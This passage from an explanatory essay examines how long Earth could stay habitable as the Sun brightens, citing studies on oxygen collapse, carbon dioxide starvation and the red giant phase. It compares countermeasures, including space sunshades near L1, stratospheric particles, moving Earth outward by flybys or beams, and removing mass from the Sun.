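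On average, oxygen fell below a tenth of its present level after 1.05 billion years, give or take 0.16 billion, and below a hundredth after 1.08 billion. The two dates are close because oxygen collapses at the end. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, while gases and minerals from Earth's interior use it up. As heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide weaken photosynthesis, production falls behind consumption until the chemistry of the air becomes unstable. Methane then builds up, oxygen drops to less than a millionth of today's level, and an orange haze may form. When Ozaki and Reinhard held the Sun's brightness constant, the long decline in oxygen disappeared.

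Some photosynthesis would continue as oxygen levels collapsed, so people could suffocate before the last plants died. People would be in danger well before oxygen fell to a tenth of its present level. In the highest permanent town, at about 5,100 metres in Peru, the air has roughly half the oxygen it has at sea level, and many residents suffer from chronic mountain sickness.

The date of one billion years for the oxygen collapse may be too early, because Ozaki and Reinhard used a climate model from the older family, which tends to overstate the warming, and assumed that weathering responds fairly strongly to temperature. With the newer values, photosynthesis would probably stay productive for longer. Nobody appears to have repeated the oxygen calculation with them, so one billion years remains the best available figure. Only about 4% of the simulations avoided the collapse, and removing all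 land plants moved it forward by just 40 million years.

### How long a reserve could be left alone

Today's ecosystems would disappear first, and the Sun's brightening would contribute almost nothing to their loss. Most species last between one and ten million years, and over ten million years the Sun brightens by less than 0.1%. Ice sheets have advanced and retreated about every 100,000 years for most of the past million. Residents who wanted to keep the present species and landscapes would have to intervene almost from the start, or accept that evolution will replace those species.

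The problems people would face depend on the weathering. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that 7 degrees of warming would make some places so hot and humid that sweating could no longer cool the body, which is fatal within hours. At 11 or 12 degrees, this would happen in most places where people now live. In the weak-weathering case, Earth warms by 7 degrees in about 450 million years and by 12 degrees in 900 million. People could still move towards the poles, where Haqq-Misra and Wolf find that conditions for complex life improve for the first 1.5 billion years. But NASA's *Under the Bright Lights of an Aging Sun* points out that a planet can have liquid water and still have a climate unfriendly to humans.

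In the strong-weathering case the weather stays pleasant, but carbon dioxide drops below 150 ppm, also after about 450 million years. Graham and colleagues think that C3 plants could survive until carbon dioxide falls to between 100 and 30 ppm, which takes 0.6 to 1 billion years in this case. People could live on maize, sorghum and other C4 crops for longer, though few of today's trees would remain.

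Adding carbon dioxide would feed the plants but also heat the planet, so adjusting the air alone can't solve the problem. A billion years from now, the 180 ppm that would suit most C3 plants would make Earth 10 degrees warmer than today.

Drifting continents could make most land uninhabitable for mammals long before the usual estimate of a billion years. In a 2023 study, Farnsworth and colleagues modelled the climate 250 million years from now, when all the continents may have merged into one. The interior would be far from the sea, volcanoes might have raised carbon dioxide, and the Sun would be about 2.5% brighter. They found that mammals could live on only 8 to 16% of the land. The forecast depends on where the continents end up and how much gas the volcanoes release, and people have technology that other mammals lack.

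| What has to survive | What ends it | Time from now |
|---|---|---|
| Today's species | Ordinary extinction | 1 to 10 million years |
| Mammals on most of the land | Heat on a single supercontinent | About 250 million years |
| C3 plants, including most trees | Too little carbon dioxide | 0.5 to 1 billion years |
| People outdoors where most now live | Heat and humidity, if weathering is weak | About 0.9 billion years |
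| Air that people can breathe | Collapse of oxygen | About 1 billion years |
| The last land plants | Heat or starvation | 1.35 to 1.87 billion years |
| Oceans | Runaway or moist greenhouse | 1.1 billion years to well over 2 billion |
| Microbes in the last cool refuges | Heat | Up to 2.8 billion years |

An Earth reserve for people could probably last 250 to 500 million years without protection from the Sun. A billion years looks like the outer limit unless the oxygen estimate is wrong. A reserve for plants might last nearly twice as long, but neighbours who relied on that figure would be protecting a planet whose human residents had died long before.

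### The red giant

The Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core about 5.4 billion years from now, when it will be 84% brighter than today. It will then swell into a red giant. According to Schröder and Smith, it will reach its greatest size 7.59 billion years from now, at 256 times its present radius, or 1.2 AU.

That is wider than Earth's present orbit, but by then the Sun will have lost a third of its mass to space. Its gravity will be weaker, so the planets' orbits will widen in proportion. If nothing else happened, Earth would move out to 1.5 AU and avoid being engulfed.

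Tides work against this. Rasio and colleagues pointed out in *Tidal Decay of Close Planetary Orbits* (1996) that an earlier calculation had left them out. Earth's gravity raises a slight bulge on the giant Sun. The Sun by then takes thousands of years to rotate once, so the bulge lags behind Earth and pulls it back. The drag grows with the sixth power of the ratio of the Sun's radius to Earth's distance, and when the Sun is near its largest, the drag would remove Earth's orbital angular momentum within a few million years. Losing a tenth of that momentum shrinks the orbit by about a fifth. Schröder and Smith calculated that the Sun would swallow Earth about 500,000 years before reaching full size. A planet now orbiting at 1.15 AU or more would escape.

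They thought Earth could survive only if the Sun's mass loss, temperature and tidal friction were all at the edge of their plausible ranges. Later work has reopened the question. Harry's simulation produces a smaller giant with about a third of the tidal drag, though he would still move Earth to 1.2 AU for safety. In *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026) calculated the tides from the physics of the Sun's interior instead of using the older approximate rule. They found weaker tides, and in their model Earth survives the first swelling while Mercury and Venus do not.

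The Sun swells a second time roughly 130 million years later, after using up the helium in its core, and this becomes the main danger to Earth. Whether Earth survives depends on how quickly the Sun sheds mass. Esseldeurs and colleagues think Earth probably will survive, and point to L₂ Puppis, a star that began with nearly the Sun's mass and is now at this stage. But the two measurements of that star's mass loss differ by a factor of about 80. Earth would easily survive at the higher rate, but the lower rate is just below the level at which Earth clearly survives in their simulations. Pairs of stars also show stronger tides than current theory predicts, although those tides may not be comparable to Earth's. Survival now looks somewhat more likely than it did in 2008, but it is far from certain.

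A reserve would need more than an orbit that just misses the Sun. Even at 1.5 AU, the giant Sun would shine on Earth about 1,200 times as strongly as it does today and heat the surface to around 1,500 K, which would melt most rock. By then, the region with the right sunlight for liquid water would lie between 49 and 71 AU, beyond Neptune. Engulfment therefore matters only if someone has already protected Earth from the Sun's brightening for billions of years. If they did so by moving Earth outward to keep its sunlight constant, Earth would pass 1.15 AU in about three billion years, well before the Sun became a giant.

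## Shading Earth from a brighter Sun

A shade in space could keep Earth's sunlight at its present level while the Sun brightened. If the Sun shines L/L₀ times as strongly as today, the shade must block a share

f = 1 − L₀/L

Under the brightening formula that Haqq-Misra and Wolf use, the share of sunlight that the shade would have to block grows by 8.35 percentage points every billion years. It would reach about 1% after 120 million years, 8% after one billion years, and 17% after two billion.

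### A sunshade near L1

Most designs place the shade near L1, about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. An object closer to the Sun than Earth is would normally orbit faster and pull ahead. At L1, Earth's gravity cancels just enough of the Sun's pull for the object to orbit in exactly a year, so it stays between Earth and the Sun. The balance is unstable because Earth pulls harder on a shade that drifts towards it and less on one that drifts away. Bahlmann, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Climate action in space*, a review of sunshade designs, note that a shade without steering would drift away within weeks. Sánchez and McInnes (2015), in *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point*, calculated that a shade could be steered without fuel by making small changes to its tilt, which change how sunlight pushes on it.

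That push also sets a minimum mass. It partly cancels the Sun's gravity, so a shade has to sit closer to the Sun than L1, and the lighter it is, the closer it has to be. To hide a share f of the Sun's face from a distance r, a disc needs a radius of

R = R☉ × (r/d) × √f

where R☉ is the Sun's radius and d is the distance from Earth to the Sun. To stay in place, it needs a mass of

M = 2κP × πR² / a(r)

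Here P is the pressure of sunlight on a black surface, a(r) is the net sunward pull on each kilogram, and κ depends on the material and is 1 for a perfect mirror. As the shade approaches L1, a(r) falls to zero and the required mass grows without limit. Much closer to the Sun, the disc has to be very large. The lightest shade sits about 2.4 million km from Earth.

*Deflective Sunshades* (Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size and mass of a disc that would reduce sunlight by 1.7%, the usual target for offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide. The disc would have a radius of 1,430 km. A mirror of that size would weigh 280 million tonnes, about the same per square metre as kitchen foil. An ideal black disc that gave off heat only from its Earth-facing side would weigh 48 million tonnes, because the escaping heat would push it back towards the Sun. Sánchez and McInnes give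 240 million and 40 million tonnes respectively.

Tilted mirrors could be lighter still. Marazzato and colleagues propose cones or slats that deflect sunlight just enough to miss Earth, which reduces sunlight's push on them but requires more surface. By their formula, perfectly reflective aluminium half a micrometre thick would balance at a tilt of about 18° and weigh about 27 million tonnes, not counting a frame. *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft*, a 2006 paper by the astronomer Roger Angel, proposes transparent screens that bend light and would weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. Each spacecraft would weigh a gram and last 50 years.

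### Hanging the shade from a counterweight

Szapudi (2023), in *Solar radiation management with a tethered sun shield*, proposes tethering a light shade to a counterweight of asteroid rock or Moon dust up to 3 million km closer to the Sun. The Sun's pull on the counterweight would hold the shade in place, allowing it to sit only 500,000 km from Earth. Szapudi estimates that a shade blocking 1.7% of sunlight would weigh 35,000 tonnes, or 3.5 million tonnes with its counterweight, which is up to a hundred times less than a shade without a tether.

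The saving is probably much smaller, because a shade cannot block more light than falls on it. To remove 1.7% of Earth's sunlight, a shade needs at least 1.7% of the area of Earth's disc, or 2.2 million km². Szapudi's formula gives 290,000 km² for a shade 500,000 km from Earth. That shade would hide 1.7% of the Sun from people near the middle of the daylit side, but most others would see the whole Sun, and the average dimming would be 0.23%. Szapudi describes his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and did not trace the light rays. At his mass per square metre, a large enough shade and its counterweight would have a mass of about 26 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of that of a similar shade without a tether.

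Nobody can yet make the tether. It would have to be at least ten times longer than a space elevator's cable, and Marazzato and colleagues consider its length a major obstacle. Bahlmann and colleagues add that Szapudi's figure for launch mass leaves out the equipment for mining the counterweight and moving it into place.

### A shade for the next two billion years

Three things change as the Sun ages. The shade has to hide a larger share of the Sun, the light pushes harder, and the Sun itself grows, by about 4% in radius after one billion years and 9% after two. The mass of an untethered shade therefore grows by a factor of

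(f / 0.017) × (L/L₀) × (R☉ then / R☉ now)²

After one billion years this is 4.9 × 1.09 × 1.09 = 5.8, and after two billion it is 9.8 × 1.20 × 1.18 = 13.9. The tethered shade in the last row needs the same share of Earth's disc whatever the Sun's size, so its mass grows slightly less.

| | 1.7% shade today | 8.4% shade, 1 billion years | 16.7% shade, 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of untethered disc | 1,430 km | 3,300 km | 4,900 km |
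| Area of untethered disc | 6.4 million km² | 34 million km² | 74 million km² |
| Mass as a mirror | 280 million tonnes | 1,600 million tonnes | 3,900 million tonnes |
| Mass as an ideal black disc | 48 million tonnes | 280 million tonnes | 670 million tonnes |
| Corrected mass with tether and counterweight | 26 million tonnes | 140 million tonnes | 310 million tonnes |

Even the mirror needed a billion years from now would weigh less than the steel the world makes in a year. Enlarging it to that size would take an average of less than two tonnes a year, but replacing it every 50 years would take 33 million tonnes a year, so the difficulty is upkeep. Taube and Seifritz, who proposed a shade specifically against the Sun's brightening in *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (2008), also consider 50 years between replacements far too short.

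Their shade would block 46% of sunlight in about five billion years. It would be a perforated screen 16,000 km in radius, large enough to cover the whole Sun as seen from anywhere on Earth. Operators could adjust the holes to give deserts less light or to protect polar ice. A reserve might not need these adjustments, because the shade would remove the same kind of light that the brightening Sun had added. In climate models, a uniform shade used against carbon dioxide leaves the poles too warm and the subtropics too cool, because the gas and the sunlight heat different places.

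### Particles in the stratosphere

In Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, the astronomer Avi Loeb suggests the simpler method of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. This would need no spacecraft, but the particles fall out within one to two years, according to *What Is Termination Shock?*, SRM360's explainer on solar geoengineering.

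Niemeier and Timmreck calculated in 2015 that offsetting this century's warming under high emissions would take about 45 million tonnes of sulphur a year, equal to five to seven Pinatubo-sized eruptions. A billion years of solar brightening adds about four times as much heat. Offsetting that would take more than four times as much sulphur, or over 180 million tonnes a year, because particles in a thicker haze clump together and reflect less light per tonne. In nine years, the aircraft would lift as much sulphur as the mirror needed a billion years from now would weigh.

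*A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) warns that the particles can also heat the stratosphere, which may alter winds, tropical rainfall and ozone. A shade in space avoids these effects. Particles are better suited to the first small corrections, or to an emergency, than to a billion years of continuous use.

### Whether a shade would also save the plants

A shade could prevent carbon dioxide starvation as well as overheating, because silicate weathering would not speed up if sunlight and temperature stayed constant. It would probably also prevent the long decline in oxygen, which did not occur in Ozaki and Reinhard's simulations with a constant Sun.

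This works only if the neighbours build the shade early or extend it slowly. If they arrived after a billion years of strong weathering, when carbon dioxide had fallen to 34 ppm, and restored today's sunlight at once, they would cause an ice age far colder than the last one. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with today's Sun, Earth averages 4 °C at 180 ppm and −8 °C at 11 ppm, which suggests roughly −3 °C at 34 ppm. The neighbours would have to extend the shade over hundreds of thousands of years while volcanoes replaced the lost carbon dioxide, or add about three trillion tonnes of it themselves.

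A shade does nothing about the cooling of Earth's interior. If volcanic activity halved while the temperature stayed the same, carbon dioxide in the soil would fall by 82 to 94%, according to the weathering equation that Graham and colleagues use and depending on the values chosen. Slowing the weathering with a shade would require cooling the planet by at least another 9 °C. Heating limestone to release its carbon dioxide would be far easier. Replacing half of today's volcanic supply would take at most a few hundred million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1% of what people now emit from fossil fuels.

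### A Dyson swarm as a sunshade

Neighbours with a Dyson swarm could also shade Earth by letting slightly less light through the gap they leave for it. This is an inference, and no published design appears to propose it. If their collectors normally turned edge-on while crossing the gap, about 8% of them, evenly spread, could stay face-on instead. In a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, this would give the neighbours an extra millionth of the Sun's output. They could also narrow the gap a little further to offset any infrared that reached Earth.

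A swarm that could freeze Earth could therefore also keep it habitable, with almost no extra effort from neighbours who already maintained a gap in the swarm. Using the swarm as a shade would not remove its other dangers, and the reserve could inspect and repair a separate shade near L1 much more easily.

A shade near L1 could also generate power. Bahlmann and colleagues describe "Dyson Dots", a 2013 proposal for a Texas-sized group of solar collectors there that would beam energy to Earth. If solar panels with 20% efficiency covered the whole shade needed a billion years from now, they would produce about 10,000 terawatts. That is 50 times the 200-terawatt ceiling on waste heat on Earth, so most of the power would have to go to industry elsewhere.

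### Replacing the Sun

A partial shade cannot protect Earth once the Sun becomes a red giant. Harry would block the Sun completely and light Earth from fusion reactors on the giant planets. In his model, the Sun at its largest spans at least 54° of Earth's sky. He therefore proposes a shade 350,000 km in radius, placed just outside the Moon's orbit. A tether weighing 6 × 10¹⁸ kg would connect it to a counterweight near L1.

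Replacing today's sunlight takes 173,000 terawatts, or 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. The reactors would combine helium and hydrogen to make nitrogen, and Harry estimates that the four giant planets hold 3.8 × 10²⁶ kg of this fuel:

3.8 × 10²⁶ kg × 1.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ J

At 5.4 × 10²⁴ J a year, this would last 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years, more than half a million times the present age of the universe. The figure assumes that all the energy reaches Earth as light. It also implies burning about 1,300 kg of fuel a second, although Harry gives 300 kg a second.

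The energy would pass through several devices that nobody has built at this scale. Reactors floating deep in Jupiter's atmosphere would send microwaves to a station in space, which would power a laser array 15 km wide. Relays would pass the light to a mirror orbiting Earth, which would spread it over the surface and reproduce day and night. Harry suggests a mirror about 10 km across, but a mirror in the 12-hour orbit that his formula gives would have to be about 190 km across to look as wide as the Sun.

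The reactor is the weakest part of Harry's proposal. He relies on a pressure of 4 billion pascals inside Jupiter to help contain fuel at about 100 million degrees. Helium under those conditions would be about a billion times less dense than in the cores of stars that burn it. The power from each kilogram is proportional to the square of the density, so the reactor would produce practically nothing. His lifetime estimate is therefore based on fuel that no known reactor could use. Deuterium burns much more easily, and Jupiter probably contains enough to replace sunlight for about four trillion years, so the general idea does not depend on burning helium.

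Heat is also a serious problem for the shade and tether. Harry's tether would be made of carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms whose quoted strength applies at 77 K. Near the red giant, an unprotected black tether would be well over 1,000 K. A single-layer shade that reflected 90% of the light would still get hot enough to radiate about 37,000 watts onto each square metre of Earth facing it, 27 times as much as sunlight delivers today. The shade would need many separate layers, like the sunshield of the James Webb Space Telescope, and far better insulation.

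### When a shade fails

Earth would warm quickly if a partial shade failed, according to climate models of solar geoengineering that ends abruptly. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 models in which the Sun dimmed gradually for 50 years to offset rising carbon dioxide, then returned to full strength. Because the models dimmed the Sun itself, they represent a space shade better than reflective particles in the atmosphere. After the dimming ended, the temperature rose about 63% of the way to its unshaded level in 6.3 years on average, give or take two years. Over the first decade, Earth warmed about four times as fast as it would have under rising carbon dioxide alone. Land and high latitudes warmed fastest.

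The gap in those models was little more than 1 °C. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's results imply a gap of 13 °C if a shade failed a billion years from now with carbon dioxide at 400 ppm. If the response took as long as it did in those models, Earth would warm by about 2 °C in the first year and 10 °C in the first decade. McCusker and colleagues (2014) describe 1 °C per decade as far beyond what would happen without geoengineering, and warn that even a few tenths of a degree per decade can strain ecosystems. If the shade failed two billion years from now, Earth would eventually warm by 60 °C, starting at four or five degrees a year.

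The oceans would give the reserve some time for repairs. SRM360 reports that if a large particle programme stopped for a year, it would lose about 20% of its cooling, which would return soon after the programme restarted. If a space shade failed, sunlight would return immediately, whereas particles would thin out over a year or two. Even so, if the shade failed a billion years from now, replacing it within a few months would limit the warming to about a degree.

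A permanent failure under a brighter Sun would be worse than one in today's climate. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of the risk, attributes the sudden warming to carbon dioxide lasting for centuries while the particles last only a year or two. Today, people could in principle remove the carbon dioxide and then retire the shade. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* would require every particle system to allow a controlled shutdown over years to a decade. But a slow shutdown would not save a reserve from a brighter Sun, because the planet would end up just as hot as after a sudden one.

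Harry writes that losing the full shade while the Sun is a red giant would destroy the biosphere within hours. That would leave no time for repairs. In his model, the Sun would deliver about 1,600 times as much power to Earth as it does today, enough to heat the whole atmosphere by 100 degrees in about 45 minutes if the ground and oceans absorbed none of it. He proposes keeping a folded emergency shade on the Moon. The shade would have to travel at about 35 km/s to reach Earth within three hours.

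### Who controls the shade

Whoever steers the shade could threaten everyone on Earth without damaging the shade itself. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (2021) notes that turning the discs could switch the shading on or off, possibly within hours or days, and describes this reversibility as a safety feature. But if a reserve depended on the shade, neighbours who controlled it could demand concessions and point to the first two degrees of warming as a warning.

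Harry considers sabotage but expects shared danger to deter it, as with nuclear weapons, because anyone who destroyed the system would die too. That reasoning holds for a civilisation that lives on Earth, but neighbours elsewhere in the solar system would lose nothing they needed, so the reserve could not rely on this deterrence.

A shade just large enough to restore today's sunlight could not freeze Earth, but the planet could overheat if someone opened the shade to let more light through. Doubling its capacity as insurance would allow an operator, a billion years from now, to cut sunlight to 9% below today's level, within the range where Earth begins to freeze completely in models. The spare shades would be safer folded and under separate control. Szapudi prefers several small shades to one large one, which would make it harder for a single fault or operator to remove all the protection.

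The reserve could own and operate a shade near L1. A large industry on Earth and the Moon could supply the mass needed, and the residents would have more than a hundred million years to learn how to maintain the shade. But the boundary of the reserve would have to extend at least 2.5 million km towards the Sun, or the shade would lie in the neighbours' territory. The residents could also keep aircraft and sulphur ready to replace part of the cooling if the shade were lost, without anyone else's permission. If the neighbours instead shaded Earth by narrowing the gap in a Dyson swarm, the residents would depend on them for the shade, because the neighbours would own every collector.

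## Moving Earth outward and removing mass from the Sun

A shade has to work every day for as long as the Sun is too bright. Moving Earth to a wider orbit would last longer, because the planet would stay at its new distance even if everyone who had moved it died out. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so constant insolation requires Earth's distance d to grow with the square root of the Sun's brightness:

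d/d₀ = √(L/L₀)

A billion years from now this gives √1.091, or about 1.045 AU. Earth would have to move outward by just under seven metres a year on average.

Moving a planet takes energy. A planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius a around a Sun of mass M has an orbital energy of −GMm/2a, where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth today, GMm/2a is 2.65 × 10³³ J. Moving the planet from a₁ to a₂ therefore takes

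ΔE = (GMm/2) × (1/a₁ − 1/a₂)

| Distance from the Sun | When it gives today's sunlight | Length of the year in present days | Energy Earth must gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.045 AU | 1 billion years | 390 | 1.1 × 10³² J |
| 1.10 AU | 2 billion years | 419 | 2.3 × 10³² J |
| 1.20 AU | 3.7 billion years | 480 | 4.4 × 10³² J |
| 1.50 AU | about 6.5 billion years | 671 | 8.8 × 10³² J |

Moving Earth outward over the first billion years would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in three and a half days. Neighbours with a Dyson swarm could easily collect that much, but they would still need a way to push the planet.

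### Taking energy from Jupiter

*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes a way to move Earth outward using gravity assists, which spacecraft already use to reach the outer planets. A large icy body from the outer solar system, with a mass of about 10¹⁹ kg, would fly past Earth roughly once every 6,000 years and give it a little orbital energy. The body would then fly past Jupiter and regain the energy it had lost. About a million passes would move Earth to 1.5 AU.

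Seen from Earth, the body arrives and leaves at the same speed, and only its direction changes. Seen from the Sun, its speed changes as well, because Earth is moving. Each kilogram of the body gives up an energy of

ΔQ = V × Δv

where V is Earth's orbital speed of 29.8 km/s and Δv is the drop in the body's speed along Earth's direction of travel. Korycansky and colleagues use an example orbit that reaches out to 650 AU, and their equations give the following figures for it. The body approaches Earth at 18.3 km/s, of which 9.2 km/s is in Earth's direction of travel. It crosses in front of Earth, 10,000 km from the planet's centre, and Earth's gravity bends its path by about 12°. Afterwards only 5.7 km/s is in Earth's direction. The drop of 3.5 km/s, multiplied by 29.8 km/s, comes to about 10⁸ J per kilogram, or 10²⁷ J for the whole body. Earth speeds up by less than six millimetres per second,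 and its orbit widens by about 56 km.

The body's new path crosses Jupiter's orbit. Earth and Jupiter line up about every 13 months, so the timing is manageable. Over the whole project, Jupiter's orbit would shrink by only 0.5%. But Jupiter gives the body too much angular momentum, which makes its next orbit less elongated than the first. Correcting this takes a velocity change of about 60 m/s at the far end of the orbit. A flyby of Saturn could reduce that to about 10 cm/s, but the body would have to pass Saturn within about 10 cm of the planned distance, and Earth, Jupiter and Saturn line up accurately enough only about once in 200,000 years. Korycansky and colleagues therefore settle for a rougher correction at Saturn, and suggest Uranus and Neptune as alternatives.

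They allow 100 m/s per pass for all corrections and estimate that this would take 10²³ J, which fusion could supply from a cube of the body's own ice about 2 km on a side. A million passes would then take 10²⁹ J, a tiny fraction of the energy Earth gains. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts only the change in the body's motion. A rocket also has to throw material backwards, and a million corrections of 100 m/s add up to a third of the speed of light. If the exhaust left at 100 km/s, each pass would use 0.1% of the body. The project would use about 1,000 such bodies, a tenth of the Kuiper belt by Harry's figures, and about 5 × 10³¹ J. Even so, the neighbours would supply only about 6% of the energy Earth gained, and Jupiter would supply the rest.

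Moving Earth with asteroid flybys is too slow to counter present-day climate change. In *Gravity-Assist as a Solution to Save Earth from Global Warming*, Rahvar (2022) proposed steering asteroids past Earth to cool it. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would require moving it about 420,000 km outward, which would take about 7,500 passes by a body of 10¹⁹ kg. Finishing in a century would require a pass every five days.

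### The dangers of a million flybys

Korycansky and colleagues write that the danger of a collision "cannot be overemphasized". They warn that a body 100 km across would sterilise Earth at least down to the level of bacteria. A ball of ice with the mass they propose would be about 270 km across, and it would hit at 21 km/s with more than 8,000 times the energy of a 10-km asteroid.

In the example above, the body would hit Earth if it arrived a little over two minutes late. A 100 m/s change in its velocity would take about 11 hours to shift it by the 4,000 km that separate a flyby from a collision. Making that change within a day would take more than three times the power of all the sunlight Earth intercepts. Its course would therefore have to be correct weeks in advance.

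The number of passes makes the risk much worse. If each pass has a chance p of ending in a collision, the chance of at least one in N passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a million passes and a one-in-a-million risk each time, Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed. Reducing the total risk to 0.1% would require a failure rate of one in a billion per pass. By comparison, airliners crash fatally about once in several million flights. Passing farther away would help, but the energy transferred is inversely proportional to the distance, so at 100,000 km the neighbours would need ten million passes.

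Each flyby would also raise a tide about ten times as strong as the Moon's, though only for minutes. Harry mentions coastal flooding as a possible result. Repeated tides from incoming bodies would make Earth spin faster. Korycansky and colleagues would cancel this by having some bodies pass Earth on their way out from the Sun, which would slow the spin.

They also expect Earth to lose the Moon unless some of the flybys move it along with Earth, but they base this on an analogy with double stars, not a calculation. A rough estimate suggests the danger is smaller. Each pass changes Earth's velocity by about 6 mm/s, whereas the Moon circles Earth at 1,000 m/s. If the passes came at random points in the Moon's orbit, the changes would mostly cancel, and a million of them would alter the size of that orbit by only about 1%. The Moon would be in danger if the passes kept coming at the same point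 in its orbit, so the neighbours would have to vary the timing.

The other planets are a harder problem. At 1.5 AU, Earth would orbit at almost the same distance from the Sun as Mars, so someone would have to move or dismantle Mars first. On the way, Earth would cross resonances, where its year forms a simple ratio with another planet's and small pulls add up. By Kepler's law, Earth's year would be twice that of Venus at 1.148 AU and two-thirds that of Mars at 1.163 AU. If Earth moved outward only as fast as the Sun brightened, it would reach these distances in about three billion years. Korycansky and colleagues suggest more frequent flybys to move Earth through the resonances faster. Jupiter's small shift might also disturb the asteroid belt, because the resonances that shape the belt would move with Jupiter.

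Collision is the main danger for the first billion years. Resonances become important later, when a reserve would already have lasted longer than it could have without intervention.

### A particle beam or a sail

Harry would replace the icy body with a steady stream of oxygen from Jupiter. A launcher near L2, the point 1.5 million km from Earth on the side away from the Sun, would fire the gas past Earth's leading edge at 6.3 km/s. The beam would run for 100 million years and stop when Earth reached 1.2 AU, beyond the 1.15 AU that Schröder and Smith thought Earth would need to escape the red giant. Misaiming a thin stream is far less serious than misaiming a 270-km body, and operators could adjust the beam to correct the Moon's orbit or Earth's rotation.

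Harry's numbers need several corrections. His energy figure of 3.5 × 10³² J would move Earth only to 1.15 AU, and reaching 1.2 AU takes 4.4 × 10³² J. He also bends the stream by 90°, which at that speed would bring it within 4,100 km of Earth's centre, so it would hit the ground. A bend of 60° at a distance of 10,000 km transfers the same energy per kilogram, 1.9 × 10⁸ J, so this mistake is easy to fix. Moving Earth to 1.2 AU would then take 0.39 Earth masses of oxygen, compared with the 4.6 to 9.2 Earth masses that Jupiter may contain. If the stream can run for only half of each year, it has to carry about 1.5 million tonnes a second, compared with Harry's figure of 120,000.

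The larger flow weakens his claim that a misdirected beam would be harmless. He assumes it would spread over 1,000 km and compares its effect to a thunderstorm. At the corrected flow, oxygen would hit the atmosphere at about 12 km/s and deliver roughly 150,000 watts per square metre, over 100 times as much as full sunlight. The gas takes more than three days to travel from the launcher. If nobody noticed the error until it arrived, Earth would receive about a seventh of the energy of a 10-km asteroid impact. That would be a disaster, but would involve about 60,000 times less energy than a collision with the icy body.

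The beam would also take a lot of energy, about 4 × 10³³ J for the whole project. Lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter's gravity takes 1.8 × 10⁹ J, ten times what that kilogram then gives to Earth. If the move began soon and took only 100 million years, Earth would reach 1.2 AU while the Sun was still too faint for that distance, and would receive about 30% less sunlight than today. Harry would make up the difference with lasers, but they wouldn't be needed if Earth moved only as fast as the Sun brightens.

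Harry also simulated the solar system for 100 million years with Earth at 1.2 AU and found no instability, but instabilities among the inner planets typically take billions of years to develop. The simulation started with Earth already in place, so it did not test the crossing of the resonances at 1.148 and 1.163 AU.

A sail might be the safest option, because nothing heavy would have to pass close to Earth. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2023) mentions a 2002 proposal by McInnes to move Earth with a large reflector. Sunlight would supply all the energy by pushing on the sail, and the sail's gravity would pull Earth along. By a simple estimate, moving Earth to 1.045 AU in a billion years takes a steady force of 1.2 × 10¹¹ newtons, which sunlight would exert on a tilted mirror about 200,000 km wide, or 16 times as wide as Earth. Narasimha and colleagues mention lasers as another way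 to move planets and stress that any such move should be very gradual.

If any of these methods simply stopped, the danger would return slowly, because Earth would keep the distance it had gained and the Sun would take about 110 million years to brighten by the next 1%. Until then, the constant sunlight would protect plants from both starvation and heat, as a sunshade would.

### Removing mass from the Sun

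Star lifting would counter the Sun's brightening by removing material from its surface. This takes weight off the core, which expands and cools slightly, so hydrogen fuses more slowly. For stars like the Sun, brightness rises with roughly the fourth power of mass, so a Sun with 1% less mass would be about 4% dimmer.

This relation gives a good estimate of how much material someone would have to remove from the Sun. To offset 9.1% of brightening over a billion years, the Sun's mass would have to fall to (1/1.091)^¼, or 97.8%, of today's. The 2.2% removed is 4.3 × 10²⁸ kg, or an average of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ kg a year.

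A smaller amount is enough if the material leaves the inner solar system. The planets' orbits then widen, as they will when the red giant sheds mass. Earth's angular momentum stays the same, which keeps the product of the Sun's mass M and Earth's distance a constant:

a = 1 AU × (M₀/M)

The sunlight reaching Earth is proportional to L/a², where L is the Sun's luminosity and a is Earth's orbital distance, so it varies with roughly the sixth power of the Sun's mass. Offsetting the Sun's brightening therefore requires removing only 2.9 × 10¹⁹ kg from it a year.

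Two proposals for altering the Sun appeared in 1985. *The Search for Technosignatures* credits the first to Hubert Reeves, who wanted to make the Sun last about ten times as long by stirring unburned hydrogen into its core, perhaps with nuclear weapons. David Criswell proposed removing mass instead and named the idea star lifting. Collectors would beam power onto small areas of the Sun's surface until gas escaped. A ring of particle accelerators around the equator would create a magnetic field that guided the gas into two jets over the poles. In one version, the accelerators would repeatedly fall towards the Sun and push themselves back with the field, squeezing out gas each time.

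Scoggins and Kipping calculated how the star would respond to losing mass, but did not address the engineering. They used MESA, a standard computer model of stars, and adjusted the mass loss at each step to keep sunlight on the planet constant. For a Sun-like star, this required removing about 0.03 times the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres each year (2.7 × 10¹⁹ kg) if the material moved beyond the planet's orbit, and 0.05 times (4.6 × 10¹⁹ kg) if it stayed inside. These rates are very close to the simple estimates. The star's hydrogen-burning life grew from 9 billion years to 11 or 12 billion.

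The real Sun would gain less time, because the star in the model began losing mass when it was 2 billion years old and the Sun is already 4.6 billion years old. Harry used the same model but started from today, with a constant loss of 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year. After 5.1 billion years the Sun had lost 0.13 of its mass, or 2.6 × 10²⁹ kg (he gives half that figure). Its core hydrogen lasted only 0.4 billion years longer, but Earth stayed in the habitable zone, where liquid water is possible, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

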